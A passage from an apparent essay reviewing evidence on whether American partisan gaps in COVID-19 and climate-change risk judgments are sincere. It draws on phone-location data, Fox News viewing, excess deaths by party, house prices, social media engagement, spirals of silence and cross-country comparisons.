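The payment was small, since a roughly 1-in-100 chance of winning at most $100 is worth about a dollar. But in the same survey, it narrowed the party gap on an explicitly political question (the survey's entry in the AEA RCT Registry mentions one about Trump's approval). A little money was apparently enough to make people drop an answer given out of party loyalty, which suggests that they believed their answers about the virus.

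### Phone locations

Allcott and colleagues also used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to check what people did. They counted weekly visits to shops, restaurants, hospitals and other public places in each county from January 27 to July 12, 2020, and compared the counts with Trump's share of the county's 2016 vote.

A simple comparison would exaggerate the influence of party. Democrats were more likely to live in dense cities, which the virus hit first, and under governments that told people to stay at home sooner. The researchers dealt with this in steps:

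- They measured changes within each county, which removes permanent differences such as how many restaurants it has.
- They compared counties in the same state in the same week, which removes the effect of state rules. The party gap shrank only slightly.
- They allowed for local stay-at-home orders, confirmed cases and deaths, population density, the share of people over 65, income, education, race, occupations, use of public transport and the weather. The gap shrank more, but it didn't disappear.

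After all three steps, a county at the 90th percentile of Republican vote share (81% for Trump) had 11.5% more visits than a county at the 10th percentile (41%) in the week of April 6, and 15.2% more in the week of May 11. With the same controls, there was no such gap in 2019, so the difference wasn't a normal spring pattern. The gap was widest for restaurants, hotels, entertainment and shops, and smaller for health care, which is harder to give up.

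Visits fell in both kinds of county, by far more than the gap between them. For every 100 visits in late January, there were only 36 in the week of April 6, and the party gap was about four visits, or 6.5% of the total fall. By the week of May 11, the gap was 15% of the fall.

The phone data roughly match what people said about themselves. In the April survey, strong Democrats reported cutting their contact with others by 72.1% and strong Republicans by 67.8%, after controls. The phone data showed a gap of about the same size, even though the most Republican counties also contained plenty of Democrats. If Republicans had been hiding their caution from pollsters, that gap should have been smaller than the survey's. The match may be partly luck, though, because the phone data measured visits to shops and the survey measured reported contact with people.

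Allcott and colleagues used these reports to put a dollar value on the disagreement. The median participant wanted $1,500 to cut off all in-person contact outside the household for a month. The estimate assumes that the first small cut in contact costs a person nothing and that the cost of each further cut rises in a straight line. For the total to reach $1,500, the final cut must cost $3,000 a month. A sensible person reduces contact until the cost of one more cut equals the expected harm from infection that it would avoid. Republicans cut contact by 67.8%, where the rate is $2,034 a month, and Democrats by 72.1%, where it is $2,163. Judging by their behaviour, Democrats therefore put the expected harm of a normal month of socialising $129 higher than Republicans did. The figure assumes that both groups found staying at home equally unpleasant.

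Gollwitzer, Martel and colleagues (2020) found a similar gap in different phone data, which tracked 15 million smartphones a day. In *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, they reported that between March and May, counties that had voted for Trump distanced 14% less than those that had voted for Clinton. A county's vote predicted distancing better than local cases, density, income, race or age did. The gap widened over time and remained after adjusting for commuting, types of job and state policies, according to the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium. Gollwitzer cautioned that the work covered counties, not individuals, and didn't show that politics caused the difference (PsyPost's *Trump-voting counties exhibited less social distancing*).

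County figures can mislead because they don't show who in the county went out. Allcott and colleagues' survey partly addresses this, since Democrats and Republicans within the same county also gave different answers, though many counties had only one participant. Their phone result no longer clearly held when they looked only at the more Republican half of counties. Nobody can measure everything that makes staying at home harder in one place than another.

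### Two hosts on the same network

Republicans might have gone out more because they believed the virus was mild, or because they minded isolation more. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) came closer to measuring the effect of belief by comparing people with similar politics who had heard different things about the virus.

Fox News showed the two most popular cable news programmes in the United States, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*, back to back, and each had about four million viewers a day. In a computer analysis of 2019 transcripts, the two were more alike than almost any other pair of programmes on Fox or its liberal rival MSNBC. But in early 2020 they covered COVID-19 differently. Tucker Carlson spent much of his January 28 show on the virus and kept warning about it throughout February, while blaming China. Sean Hannity hardly mentioned it for most of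 February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against Trump. By mid-March he was taking it as seriously as Carlson.

In April, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 or older who watched Fox News, and asked when they had changed their behaviour, for instance by washing their hands more or avoiding large events. Compared with viewers of other Fox programmes, Hannity's viewers reported changing four to five days later and Carlson's viewers three to four days earlier. But people may misremember such dates, and those who didn't want to worry may have chosen Hannity for that reason.

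To isolate the programme's effect, the researchers needed something that led people to watch *Hannity* for reasons unrelated to the virus. They used the time of day when people in an area tend to have their televisions on. More people end up watching Hannity where Fox is popular and many televisions are on during his hour, whether or not they prefer him to Carlson. Either condition alone could affect the spread of the virus, because people who stay in to watch television aren't in bars, and areas that like Fox may trust scientists less. So the researchers controlled for both and used only the extra viewing when the two coincide. They measured viewing habits among households that weren't watching Fox, and Fox's popularity outside the two hosts' hours, so that a local taste for Hannity couldn't influence either measure.

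This combination had no significant relationship with a county's Republican vote, its income or its residents' belief in human-caused climate change, but it did predict deaths. Counties where *Hannity*'s audience was one standard deviation larger relative to Carlson's had 26% more COVID-19 deaths by March 28 and 38% more by April 4. A plain comparison of counties, without the television-habit method, gave only 4% for March 28, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

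The timing is more convincing. The difference between the two hosts' coverage was greatest in mid-February. The difference in their viewers' behaviour peaked about two weeks later, the effect on cases about two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths later still. A permanent difference between counties wouldn't produce that sequence. Some of the effect could still come from other programmes, because people who turn on the television for *Hannity* may keep watching Fox afterwards.

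People are unlikely to start washing their hands a few days earlier just to impress a pollster, so Hannity's and Carlson's viewers seem to have believed what they heard. The researchers found similar trust in an experiment that offered Fox and MSNBC viewers a prize for answering a factual question and let them choose a television clip to help. About 75% of the Fox viewers and 60% of the MSNBC viewers picked an opinion programme over a news programme. Raising the prize from $10 to $100 made no difference.

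Carlson's viewers also show that a conservative audience could come to fear the virus when an ally warned of it and blamed a foreign rival. The immigration story in the Zika experiment had a similar effect on hierarchical individualists.

### Deaths before and after the vaccine

Death records don't depend on what people tell pollsters. Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records. This showed the party of each person who died, which county figures can't do. The party registrations dated from 2017, three years before the pandemic, so people switching party during it couldn't affect the comparison.

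The researchers used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many people of each party and age group would normally have died in each county. Excess deaths are the deaths above that number. The last column compares voters of the same age in the same state and week.

| Period | Republican excess deaths | Democratic excess deaths | Adjusted gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 |
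| April to December 2021, after all adults could get one | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 |

In the first period, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. In the second, it was between 6.0 and 9.3 points, allowing for the margin of error. For every 1,000 deaths normally expected in each party between April and December 2021, about 1,258 Republicans and 1,181 Democrats died. The gap was widest in counties with lower vaccination rates and nearly vanished in those with the highest.

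This pattern suggests that differences in vaccination contributed to the gap, but the data don't include causes of death or show who was vaccinated, and they leave out voters with no party, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. Wallace and colleagues adjusted for age and state but couldn't adjust for each person's illnesses, race, income or health insurance. Republicans and Democrats already differed in these ways before April 2021, when they died at similar rates, so these differences would explain the later gap only if they began to matter more, perhaps because the Delta variant arrived.

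The gap also varied by state and age. Most of it came from Ohio, and Florida had no statistically significant gap over the whole pandemic period. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. Ohio's records identify a party only for people who had recently voted in its primary, while Florida's include anyone who registered with one, so the Ohio voters may have been more committed partisans. The estimates also depend on the method used. An earlier version of the study, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines became available at 10.4 points.

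There was no gap in deaths between the parties in the first year, even though Republicans took fewer precautions. One likely reason is that the difference was small compared with the precautions everyone was taking. Another is that precautions protect other people. A Democrat who stays at home is less likely to infect his Republican neighbour, and a Republican who goes to a crowded bar may infect Democrats. A vaccine's protection against death goes mainly to the person who gets it, so a difference in vaccination affects each party's deaths much more clearly.

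### Homes that may flood

Climate change is harder to study this way because one person's precautions barely affect their own risk. Buying a house on the coast is an exception. Someone who only pretends to doubt that the sea is rising should still be unwilling to pay full price for a home that may flood.

Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis (2020), in *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?*, combined flood projections for individual homes with local measures of belief in climate change. According to Mirova's *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?*, their data covered more than ten million home sales. Homes projected to be underwater sold for less in neighbourhoods where people believed in climate change than similarly threatened homes did where more people denied it.

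In Baldauf and colleagues' model, sceptics don't buy enough of the discounted homes to eliminate the discount, because buyers also want neighbours like themselves. A sceptic may pass up a discounted home to avoid living among believers.

Using flood projections for each home separates flood risk from an area's general appeal, but the prices still don't show exactly what buyers disagreed about. In *Does climate change affect property prices?*, the same researchers note that some buyers may expect sea walls to protect the house. A buyer may also accept that the sea is rising but plan to sell before the house floods. The study also compares neighbourhoods by belief rather than party. Other research on whether house prices reflect climate risk has had mixed results.

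In a 2022 article, Asaf Bernstein and colleagues compared homes in the same postal area, at similar heights and distances from the coast, and found that those exposed to rising seas were increasingly likely to have Republican owners. Because the homes were similarly close to the coast, a Republican preference for living by the sea cannot explain the result. Republicans may still differ from Democrats in how much they mind risk of any kind, or in how long they expect to stay, and either difference could contribute to it.

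### How much was conviction

Most of the party gap in judgments of COVID-19 risk seems to have been sincere. Paying people for correct answers removed about half of the gap on ordinary political facts but none of the gap on predicted cases, and people's movements differed by party in the same direction as their answers. Questions that ask people to rate Trump, the news media or public health officials are more like the political questions in Bullock and colleagues' experiment, so the answers probably include more display of party loyalty.

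No comparable figure is possible for climate change. House prices suggest that some of the disagreement is real, but they reflect only a small part of the population and a risk that is decades away. A good deal of the 54-point gap in Gallup's 2026 poll could come from people displaying their political identity rather than reporting what they believe, without affecting those prices.

This favours dismissal over reward as an explanation of the COVID-19 gap. If the gap had come mostly from reward, it should have shrunk when people had something to gain from being accurate. But sincere beliefs can come from a group, as Kuran and Sunstein expected, and Hannity's viewers had little reason to doubt a host they trusted.

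A survey answer has no practical consequences for the person giving it, so even a small pleasure in siding with one's party can decide it. But an older person who refused a vaccine could die. Kahan's argument that it is rational to believe what one's party believes works for climate change, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but not for a 75-year-old deciding whether to get vaccinated. Vaccination is also easy to keep private, unlike wearing a mask. A Republican who only wanted to look loyal could have told everyone he was refusing the vaccine and then quietly had it. If many had done so, the vaccine should not have led to a gap in death rates between Republicans and Democrats.

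Vaccine refusal is an imperfect measure of how much someone fears the virus. Someone may fear COVID-19 but fear the vaccine more, while someone who thinks both are harmless may get vaccinated because an employer requires it.

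## Social approval and silence: who speaks about a danger

In Kuran and Sunstein's theory, social approval encourages some people to speak about a danger, and disapproval silences others. For example, a Republican who worries about climate change may never mention it, while a Democrat who worries only a little may post about it every day. Friends and neighbours can judge only by what they hear, so people who speak have more influence on what a group seems to think.

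### Shares for posts about the other party

Approval is easier to study on social media because the sites count it. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress. They counted the words in each post that expressed emotion and those that referred to either side of politics, including politicians' names. They then estimated how the number of shares changed with each extra word of these kinds, allowing for factors such as the account's number of followers.

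| Each extra word that | Change in shares |
|---|---|
| refers to the rival side | +67% |
| refers to the account's own side | +5% (could be chance) |
| expresses negative emotion | +14% |
| is both moral and emotional | +10% |
| expresses positive emotion | −5% |

Each word about the rival side, such as a rival's name, was associated with about 41% more shares for posts by news outlets and 99% more for posts by members of Congress. Posts about rivals also drew many more "angry" and "haha" reactions.

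A word that refers to a rival isn't necessarily hostile. One of the most shared Facebook posts from a liberal outlet just announced Trump's impeachment. Rathje and colleagues couldn't see who shared the posts, and politicians may name their rivals most on days when the news would attract attention anyway. Most of the posts date from 2016 to 2020, but Trump's name alone doesn't explain the result, because general labels such as "leftist" and "right-wing" had an even larger effect (91%).

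A political crisis can change which kinds of posts draw engagement on social media. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers July 2024, when a gunman tried to kill Trump and Biden ended his campaign. Hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement, but immediately after these events, solidarity with one's own side predicted engagement better than it had before.

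These studies are better evidence that people are rewarded for talking about rivals than that they are rewarded for voicing fear. A post about a danger can also be about rivals if it blames them. In one popular tweet from Rathje and colleagues' data, a liberal outlet accused Vice President Mike Pence of lying about COVID-19 cases in Oklahoma. In a popular Facebook post, a Republican member of Congress accused Democrats of making a COVID-19 vaccine harder to develop. Judging by the averages, a post that only described the virus would have spread less. Politicians who want attention therefore have a reason to mention the other party when they post about a danger.

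Approval may also change what people say next. William Brady and colleagues argued in 2021 that approval teaches social media users to express more outrage. Earlier work by Brady found that tweets on contentious subjects got about 20% more retweets for each moral-emotional word, according to *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*. But outrage is different from worry, since someone can be outraged at people who ignore a danger or at people who exaggerate it.

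### Why worried people keep quiet

In *Climate of silence*, Geiger and Swim (2016) tested whether students at Pennsylvania State University avoided talking about climate change because they misjudged what other students thought about it. Psychologists call this kind of misjudgment pluralistic ignorance.

The first study involved 305 students who did not doubt climate change. They picked the graph they thought best showed other students' opinions about it. Six weeks later, they imagined working in the library with four classmates when the conversation turned to the weather, and rated how likely they would be to discuss climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). The average was −0.85 among students who had thought most others doubted climate change and −0.23 among those who had thought most were concerned, so both groups leaned towards keeping quiet. The difference accounted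 for only about 3% of the variation in the answers. Students' willingness to talk was unrelated to what they thought about the American public's opinions.

In the initial screening, 38% of students placed themselves in the two most concerned groups, and another 27% called themselves "cautious". "Most were concerned" was therefore the correct answer only if the cautious students count as concerned. But just 9% were doubters or nonbelievers, so students who thought most others doubted climate change were clearly wrong.

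The first study couldn't establish whether misjudging others made students quiet, so Geiger and Swim ran an experiment with 194 more students. Students in a classroom gave their opinions with electronic clickers and then saw a fake graph of the class's answers. Some classes saw a graph showing that most people in the room were concerned, and others saw one showing that most were not. The students then said how willing they were to join a discussion that was about to start. Concerned students were more willing when they thought the class was concerned, and doubters were more willing, by about the same amount, when they thought it wasn't.

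In both studies, students were reluctant to speak partly because they expected to seem less competent to people who disagreed with them. Fear of being disliked did not explain their reluctance. In Kuran and Sunstein's example, by contrast, others treat worried people as fanatics. The students seem to have been more afraid of losing an argument about science. But they were facing classmates they might never speak to again, and fear of being disliked could matter more among friends or relatives.

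### How a false impression keeps itself going

In an article by Lisa Munoz, Nathan Geiger explains what researchers call a spiral of silence. People who think others disagree with them avoid the subject. When most people avoid it, others conclude that hardly anyone shares their view, so they stay silent too.

In a hypothetical office of 100 people, 60 worry about climate change. Ten of the 60 will say so whatever their colleagues think. Another 20 will say so if they think at least 30% of the office is worried, and the last 30 will say so if they think at least half is. After the first month, everyone estimates how many colleagues are worried by counting those who have said so.

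- If everyone starts with the correct estimate of 60%, all 60 speak and the estimate stays correct.
- If a television report about sceptics makes everyone think that only 40% are worried, 30 people speak. The estimate then falls to 30%, which is just high enough to keep those 30 talking, while the other 30 stay quiet.
- If the first estimate is 20%, only ten people speak, and the estimate falls to 10%.

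The same 60 people are worried in all three cases. When people underestimate how many of their colleagues are worried, they stay quiet, and the silence seems to confirm their estimate. In the earlier example of speaking thresholds, leaders' approval or rejection started the process, but here a wrong guess is enough. An anonymous poll of the office could undo it by showing the quiet people that most of their colleagues agree with them.

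In an office where most people did doubt the danger, the same poll could discourage the worried minority from speaking. Many Republicans who worry about climate change may be in that position. Only 6% of Republicans tell Gallup that they worry a great deal about it, so one who does is right to think that few others in the party feel as strongly.

### How badly Americans misjudge each other

For *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (2022), Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 adults in April and May 2021 to guess what percentage of Americans held various opinions on climate change. They compared the guesses with Yale polls published in 2021, which used the same descriptions of the policies.

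| Opinion | Share in the polls | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat worried about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| Supports a carbon tax, with the money used to cut other taxes | 67% | 37% |
| Supports solar and wind power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| Supports making all electricity renewable by 2035 | 66% | 40% |
| Supports a Green New Deal, a programme of clean energy and jobs | 66% | 38% |

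On each question, between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but Democrats also thought each opinion was a minority view. People were no better at guessing opinion in their own state.

The true gap may be smaller than the table suggests. Many participants answered 25% or 50%, which looks like rough guessing. The description of the Green New Deal listed benefits but no costs, and some participants may have pictured how Americans would vote on it, not how they would answer a pollster. Some people may also exaggerate their concern in polls. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* used list experiments to look for hidden doubters in Germany and the United States. Participants say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones, so they can admit to an unpopular view without anyone knowing.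 If doubters hide their views from pollsters, that is also preference falsification, but it makes public concern look higher than it is.

The results give only weak support to the idea that people learn what others think from the talk around them. If they did, guesses should be much more accurate in places where more people voice concern. After adjustment for personal politics and other differences, guesses were off by 25.5 points in the states with the largest margins for Biden and by 28.1 points in those with the largest margins for Trump. However, where someone lives is only a rough guide to what their friends and colleagues say.

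Sparkman and colleagues also asked about Americans in general, but a Republican deciding whether to bring up climate change at a family dinner needs to know what other Republicans think. Van Boven and colleagues' participants overestimated how much party influenced other people, so many Republicans may misjudge each other's views too.

People outside the United States make similar mistakes. In interviews with nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries in 2021 and 2022, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming. On average, people guessed that 43% of people in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country. Conflict between American parties therefore can't be the main reason people underestimate one another's willingness to contribute, though it could still affect who speaks up.

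### The defeat of Bob Inglis

Politicians who say something unpopular with their own voters can lose their seats. In the first round of South Carolina's June 2010 Republican primary, Representative Bob Inglis won 27% of the vote and Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, won 39% (Roll Call, *The Inglis Patient's Diagnosis*, 2010). Gowdy won the runoff two weeks later with 71% (Washington Examiner, *S.C. conservatives put Rep. Inglis out of work*, 2010). Before he left office, Inglis told an interviewer that his "most enduring heresy was just saying that climate change was real", which he thought had hurt him more than anything else, according to an excerpt published by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

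Reporters who covered the race gave climate change less weight in Inglis's defeat. He had voted against the 2007 troop increase in Iraq and for the 2008 bank bailout. In 2009 he voted to rebuke Joe Wilson, a fellow South Carolina Republican, for shouting "You lie!" at President Obama. He had also told constituents to turn off the Fox News host Glenn Beck. Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go* called the bailout his "biggest sin" and listed climate legislation among the others. The Washington Examiner also blamed the bailout and didn't mention climate change. Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* (2010) mentioned that his environmental work had occasionally angered conservatives.

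Other politicians' results offer a rough test of how much the bailout vote mattered. Gresham Barrett, another South Carolina Republican who had voted for the bailout, lost a runoff for governor on the same day by 65% to 35%, according to The American Spectator's *Good-Bye, ‘Bailout Bob’ Inglis*, which welcomed his defeat. This suggests that supporting the bailout could badly hurt a candidate, whatever their views on climate. But the state's whole House delegation had voted for it, according to the Washington Examiner, and Wilson kept his seat. Inglis had also beaten a primary challenger fairly easily in 2008, after his vote on Iraq.

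Climate change was probably one of several issues that made Inglis look too moderate, even though he had voted with his party 95% of the time in 2009. His own explanation, that he lost over climate change, deserves some weight, but a defeated politician might prefer to think he lost over a scientific truth than over a bank bailout. His defeat is weak evidence that Republican voters punish concern about the climate. It could still have frightened other Republicans into keeping quiet if they believed his account, whether or not it was right.

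### Masks and moral condemnation

During the pandemic, a face mask could show which side someone was on before they said anything. In *When face masks signal social identity* (2021), Powdthavee, Riyanto and colleagues had 615 Americans play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each does best if only the other cooperates. When the researchers didn't draw attention to masks, people who wore them were no more cooperative than people who didn't.

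That changed when players knew whether their partner wore a mask. Non-wearers were 23 percentage points less likely than wearers to cooperate with a partner who wore one, and 26 points more likely to cooperate with a partner who didn't. Each group favoured its own kind, but because these figures compare one group with the other, we can't tell from them how much of the difference was generosity towards similar people and how much was hostility towards the rest.

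The meaning of a mask also depends on time and place. Schönweitz, Eichinger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 413 people in five European countries for *The Social Meanings of Artifacts* and found that this meaning changed drastically in the first months of the pandemic.

People also judged each other's characters by how they responded to the virus. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik (2022), in *Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health*, define moralization as a morally neutral issue taking on moral significance, and say it is often harmful. *Should governments moralize health?* describes a study of how people judged someone suspected of infecting others. When the suspect was unvaccinated, vaccinated participants judged that person less moral and trustworthy than unvaccinated participants did. It also quotes the linguist Noam Chomsky as saying that people who refused vaccines should be isolated,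 and that how they would then get food was "actually their problem".

Maja Graso and colleagues wrote in 2021 about the moral condemnation of people who questioned pandemic restrictions. Someone could accept that the virus was dangerous and still have good reasons to question a rule. *Moral Identity Predicts Adherence to COVID‐19 Mitigation Procedures Depending on Political Ideology* notes that many people lost their jobs or businesses because of restrictions, while others could work from home. But if listeners took a question about closing schools as a sign of indifference to deaths, parents who had doubts about the closures had a reason to stay quiet.

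If some Republicans went without masks to avoid dirty looks and some Democrats kept quiet about their doubts over school closures, each party would seem more united in public than it was in private. The mask experiment can't show how often this happened, because it compared mask wearers with non-wearers, not Republicans with Democrats.

### Private worry and public speech in the same people

Few studies measure both how worried people are and what they say in public. Rathje and colleagues analyzed millions of posts but didn't know what the people sharing them believed. Sparkman and colleagues asked people to guess other people's views, without recording what anyone said in conversation.

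*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* reports that belief in climate change averaged 85.7% across 63 countries, while willingness to share information about it on social media averaged 56.9%, ranging from 17.6% in Latvia to 93.3% in Kenya. The data include 59,508 people, according to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*. Some of the gap between belief and sharing may be self-censorship, but many people rarely post about anything, and people can believe in climate change without worrying about it.

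*Emotional reactions to climate change* asked people in France, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom whether they would challenge someone who said they didn't care about climate change. The answers may overstate how many people would speak up, because saying yes to a researcher is easier than arguing with a relative.

Geiger and Swim came closest, because they recorded each student's own concern and then, in the experiment, asked about a discussion that was about to happen. But they varied what students believed about their classmates' views, rather than their party's. A better test would ask Republicans and Democrats privately how worried they are and what they think other members of their party believe, then record whether they raise the subject with those members. If disapproval is keeping people quiet, worried Republicans who think their party disagrees should speak less often than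 equally worried Republicans who think it agrees.

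## Other countries and other dangers: where concern did not split by party

Most of the evidence so far comes from one country and from two dangers that divided its parties, so almost anything climate change and COVID-19 have in common could look like the cause. To narrow down the possible causes, we need to look at dangers that didn't divide that country's parties, and at countries where the parties didn't divide over climate change or COVID-19.

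### Climate scepticism in 25 countries

In spring 2016, researchers in Australia surveyed people in 25 countries and territories about the causes of climate change and their politics. About 4,000 people, roughly 160 in each place, passed a check that they were reading the questions. The figures below are correlations between climate scepticism and placing oneself on the political right.

| Place | Correlation |
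|---|---|
| United States | 0.44 |
| Australia | 0.30 |
| Japan | 0.20 |
| Canada | 0.16 |
| Britain | 0.08 |
| Brazil | 0.08 |
| Germany | −0.04 |
| India | −0.20 |
| All 25 combined | 0.09 |

Political position could account for about 19% of the variation in scepticism in the United States, but less than 1% in Britain. In India, people on the right were slightly less sceptical than people on the left. The researchers also compared scepticism with calling oneself conservative, individualism, support for hierarchy and belief in conspiracy theories. All five correlations, including the one with political position, were highest in the United States. Across all the countries, about three-quarters of the correlations were too weak to distinguish from chance.

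With only 160 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, so some of those weak relationships may be real. The American figure for left and right also isn't clearly different from the Australian one. Still, being conservative doesn't lead people to doubt climate change in every country.

Leaders may be part of the reason. In 1989 Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, urged the United Nations to act on warming. Money may also matter, because ideology tended to matter more in countries that emit more carbon per person. Cutting emissions would cost people in those countries more, and their fossil fuel companies have more to defend, so the pattern is consistent with both dislike of the remedy and organised denial. Twenty-five countries are too few to separate these explanations. The United States and Australia also share a language and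 a powerful owner of conservative media, Rupert Murdoch.

### COVID-19 in Canada

COVID-19 allows a closer comparison, because the United States and Canada faced the same virus at about the same time and considered similar remedies. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Eric Merkley, who had studied climate news with Stecula, and his colleagues checked whether Canadian politicians disagreed about the virus. They read all 1,260 tweets about it that members of the three main national parties in Parliament sent between January 1 and March 28, 2020. None of the tweets suggested that people were exaggerating the danger, and all three parties urged distancing and handwashing about equally.

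The public didn't divide much either. In 87 municipalities, the Conservative share of the vote was not significantly related to how often people searched Google for "coronavirus". In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April, supporters of the three parties rated the seriousness of the virus similarly, after the researchers adjusted for ideology and demographics. Adjusting for ideology removes some of the difference between parties, but Merkley's team describes that difference as very small to begin with.

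Canadians' concern did vary with ideology. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most consistently left-wing Canadians rated the seriousness of the virus at 0.87 and the most consistently right-wing at 0.71. A gap of this size might exist even when leaders send no opposing cues. But many Canadians follow American news, so some on the right may have picked up their doubts from American politicians.

The agreement fits the theory of party cues, though other differences between the countries may have contributed to it. Conservatives governed Ontario and Alberta, so both main parties had to manage the outbreak somewhere. The study covers only the first weeks of the outbreak. In early 2022, truckers blockaded central Ottawa to protest vaccine rules, and some Conservative members of Parliament supported them.

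### Bolsonaro's speeches in Brazil

Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, dismissed the virus as a little flu while state governors were closing schools. Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2021), in *More than Words*, tested whether his supporters acted on what he said. They used location data from about 60 million phones to calculate the share of phones in each municipality that stayed within 450 metres of home each day.

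They focused on March 15, 2020, when Bolsonaro joined a crowd of demonstrators, and March 24, when he attacked the restrictions in a broadcast that every television and radio station had to carry. They counted a municipality as pro-government if his share of the 2018 vote there was above the median for its state. This let them compare places under the same governor. They also allowed for poverty, how rural a place was and the timing of state rules.

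Before the two events, the municipalities showed almost no sign of diverging. Afterwards, the share staying at home fell by about 1.1 percentage points in pro-government places relative to the others, a difference that lasted at least a week. In-person card spending rose in those places, but online spending didn't. Bolsonaro's other official broadcasts, in which he didn't criticise distancing, had no such effect.

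The 1.1-point effect was small. It was about 4% of the national rise in the share of people staying at home, from 25% in February to 53% in early April. In the American phone data, the party gap in early April was a similar 6.5% of the total change. Ajzenman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether Bolsonaro's supporters followed him by going out more or his opponents reacted against him by staying at home more.

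A president's hostility to a vaccine doesn't always have a lasting effect. Brazilian municipalities that had voted for Bolsonaro were slower to get vaccinated at first, but by mid-March 2022 the vote for him had no effect on the share of people with two doses, other things being equal, according to Medical Xpress (2022).

### Two vaccines against sexually transmitted viruses

The Zika researchers contrast the HPV and hepatitis B vaccines, an unusually close comparison within the United States. Kahan (2013), in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines*, traces the fight over the HPV vaccine to decisions by its manufacturer, Merck.

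Merck asked regulators for a fast-track review of its HPV vaccine. That limited the vaccine to girls at first, because the urgent reason to approve it was to prevent cervical cancer. Merck campaigned for states to require the vaccine for school so that it would be established before a rival's vaccine won approval. Kahan says that without the fast track, regulators would have approved both vaccines for boys and girls three years later.

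Kahan and Landrum (2017) argue in *A Tale of Two Vaccines* that Merck's choice of allies made things worse. Merck paid a group called Women in Government to lobby for the requirement, although the group's support for sex education and abortion rights put off religious conservatives. Merck also funded the campaign of Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, who ordered vaccination for schoolgirls. The Texas legislature overturned his order after journalists uncovered the payments. Dozens of states considered a requirement in those years, but only Virginia, where Merck had agreed to open a factory, kept one. Groups on the religious right had earlier promised not to oppose the vaccine if states didn't make it compulsory.

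Hepatitis B vaccination had instead become a school requirement through public health boards, which rarely make the news. When legislators were arguing over HPV vaccination, about 90% of children had received the hepatitis B vaccine. By 2013, only 33% of adolescent girls and 7% of boys had completed the HPV course.

Those figures exaggerate the effect of the controversy. Schools required the other vaccine but mostly did not require the HPV vaccine, and a requirement raises vaccination even among parents who have no opinion. 11-year-olds also see doctors less often than babies do. Kahan's experiments are more direct evidence. Balanced information about the HPV vaccine increased disagreement between people with opposing cultural outlooks. But when nothing suggested that the vaccine was a matter of group conflict, people of every outlook gave a lot of weight to expert opinion.

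The hepatitis B vaccine has since become divisive too. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Although Public Overwhelmingly Supports Hepatitis B Vaccine for a Newborn, Partisan Differences* (2025) reports that in late 2025, 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, including independents who lean towards each party, said they would be likely to recommend it for a newborn in their household. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., President Trump's health secretary, had argued that most infants were not at risk of infection. Days after the survey, advisers he had appointed voted 8–3 to stop recommending the vaccine at birth when the mother tests negative, according to KFF's *Very Few Parents Report Skipping or Delaying the Hepatitis B Vaccine* (2025).

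The disease hadn't changed, so its characteristics can't explain why the parties now disagree. Kennedy's criticism and the earlier dispute over COVID-19 vaccines are both possible causes. Parents' behaviour may be changing more slowly than their stated opinions, since only 9% told KFF that they had skipped or delayed the vaccine.

### Ebola in 2014

In 2014 Republicans were more worried about Ebola than Democrats were. Doctors in Dallas diagnosed the first case in the United States on September 30, five weeks before the midterm elections, and two nurses who had treated the patient caught the virus. In mid-October, Pew Research Center (2014) found that 49% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats were worried that they or someone in their family would be exposed, as reported in AFP's *In US, Ebola fears rise but most confident in response* (2014). Two weeks earlier, the gap had been 3 points.

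Republican politicians were then demanding a ban on travel from West Africa, which President Obama opposed. The gap may therefore reflect party cues, but people may also have been judging the president. Early that October, 69% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were confident that the government could prevent a major outbreak, according to ABC News Radio's *Most Americans Confident in US Government’s Ability to Prevent Ebola Outbreak* (2014). In 2005, when George W. Bush was president, 74% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats were confident in the government's handling of bird flu.

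### Ozone and genetically modified food

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. An American scientific panel reported the problem in 1976, and by 1978 the government had moved to ban CFCs in sprays. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Ronald Reagan, a Republican who had campaigned against regulation, backed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0.

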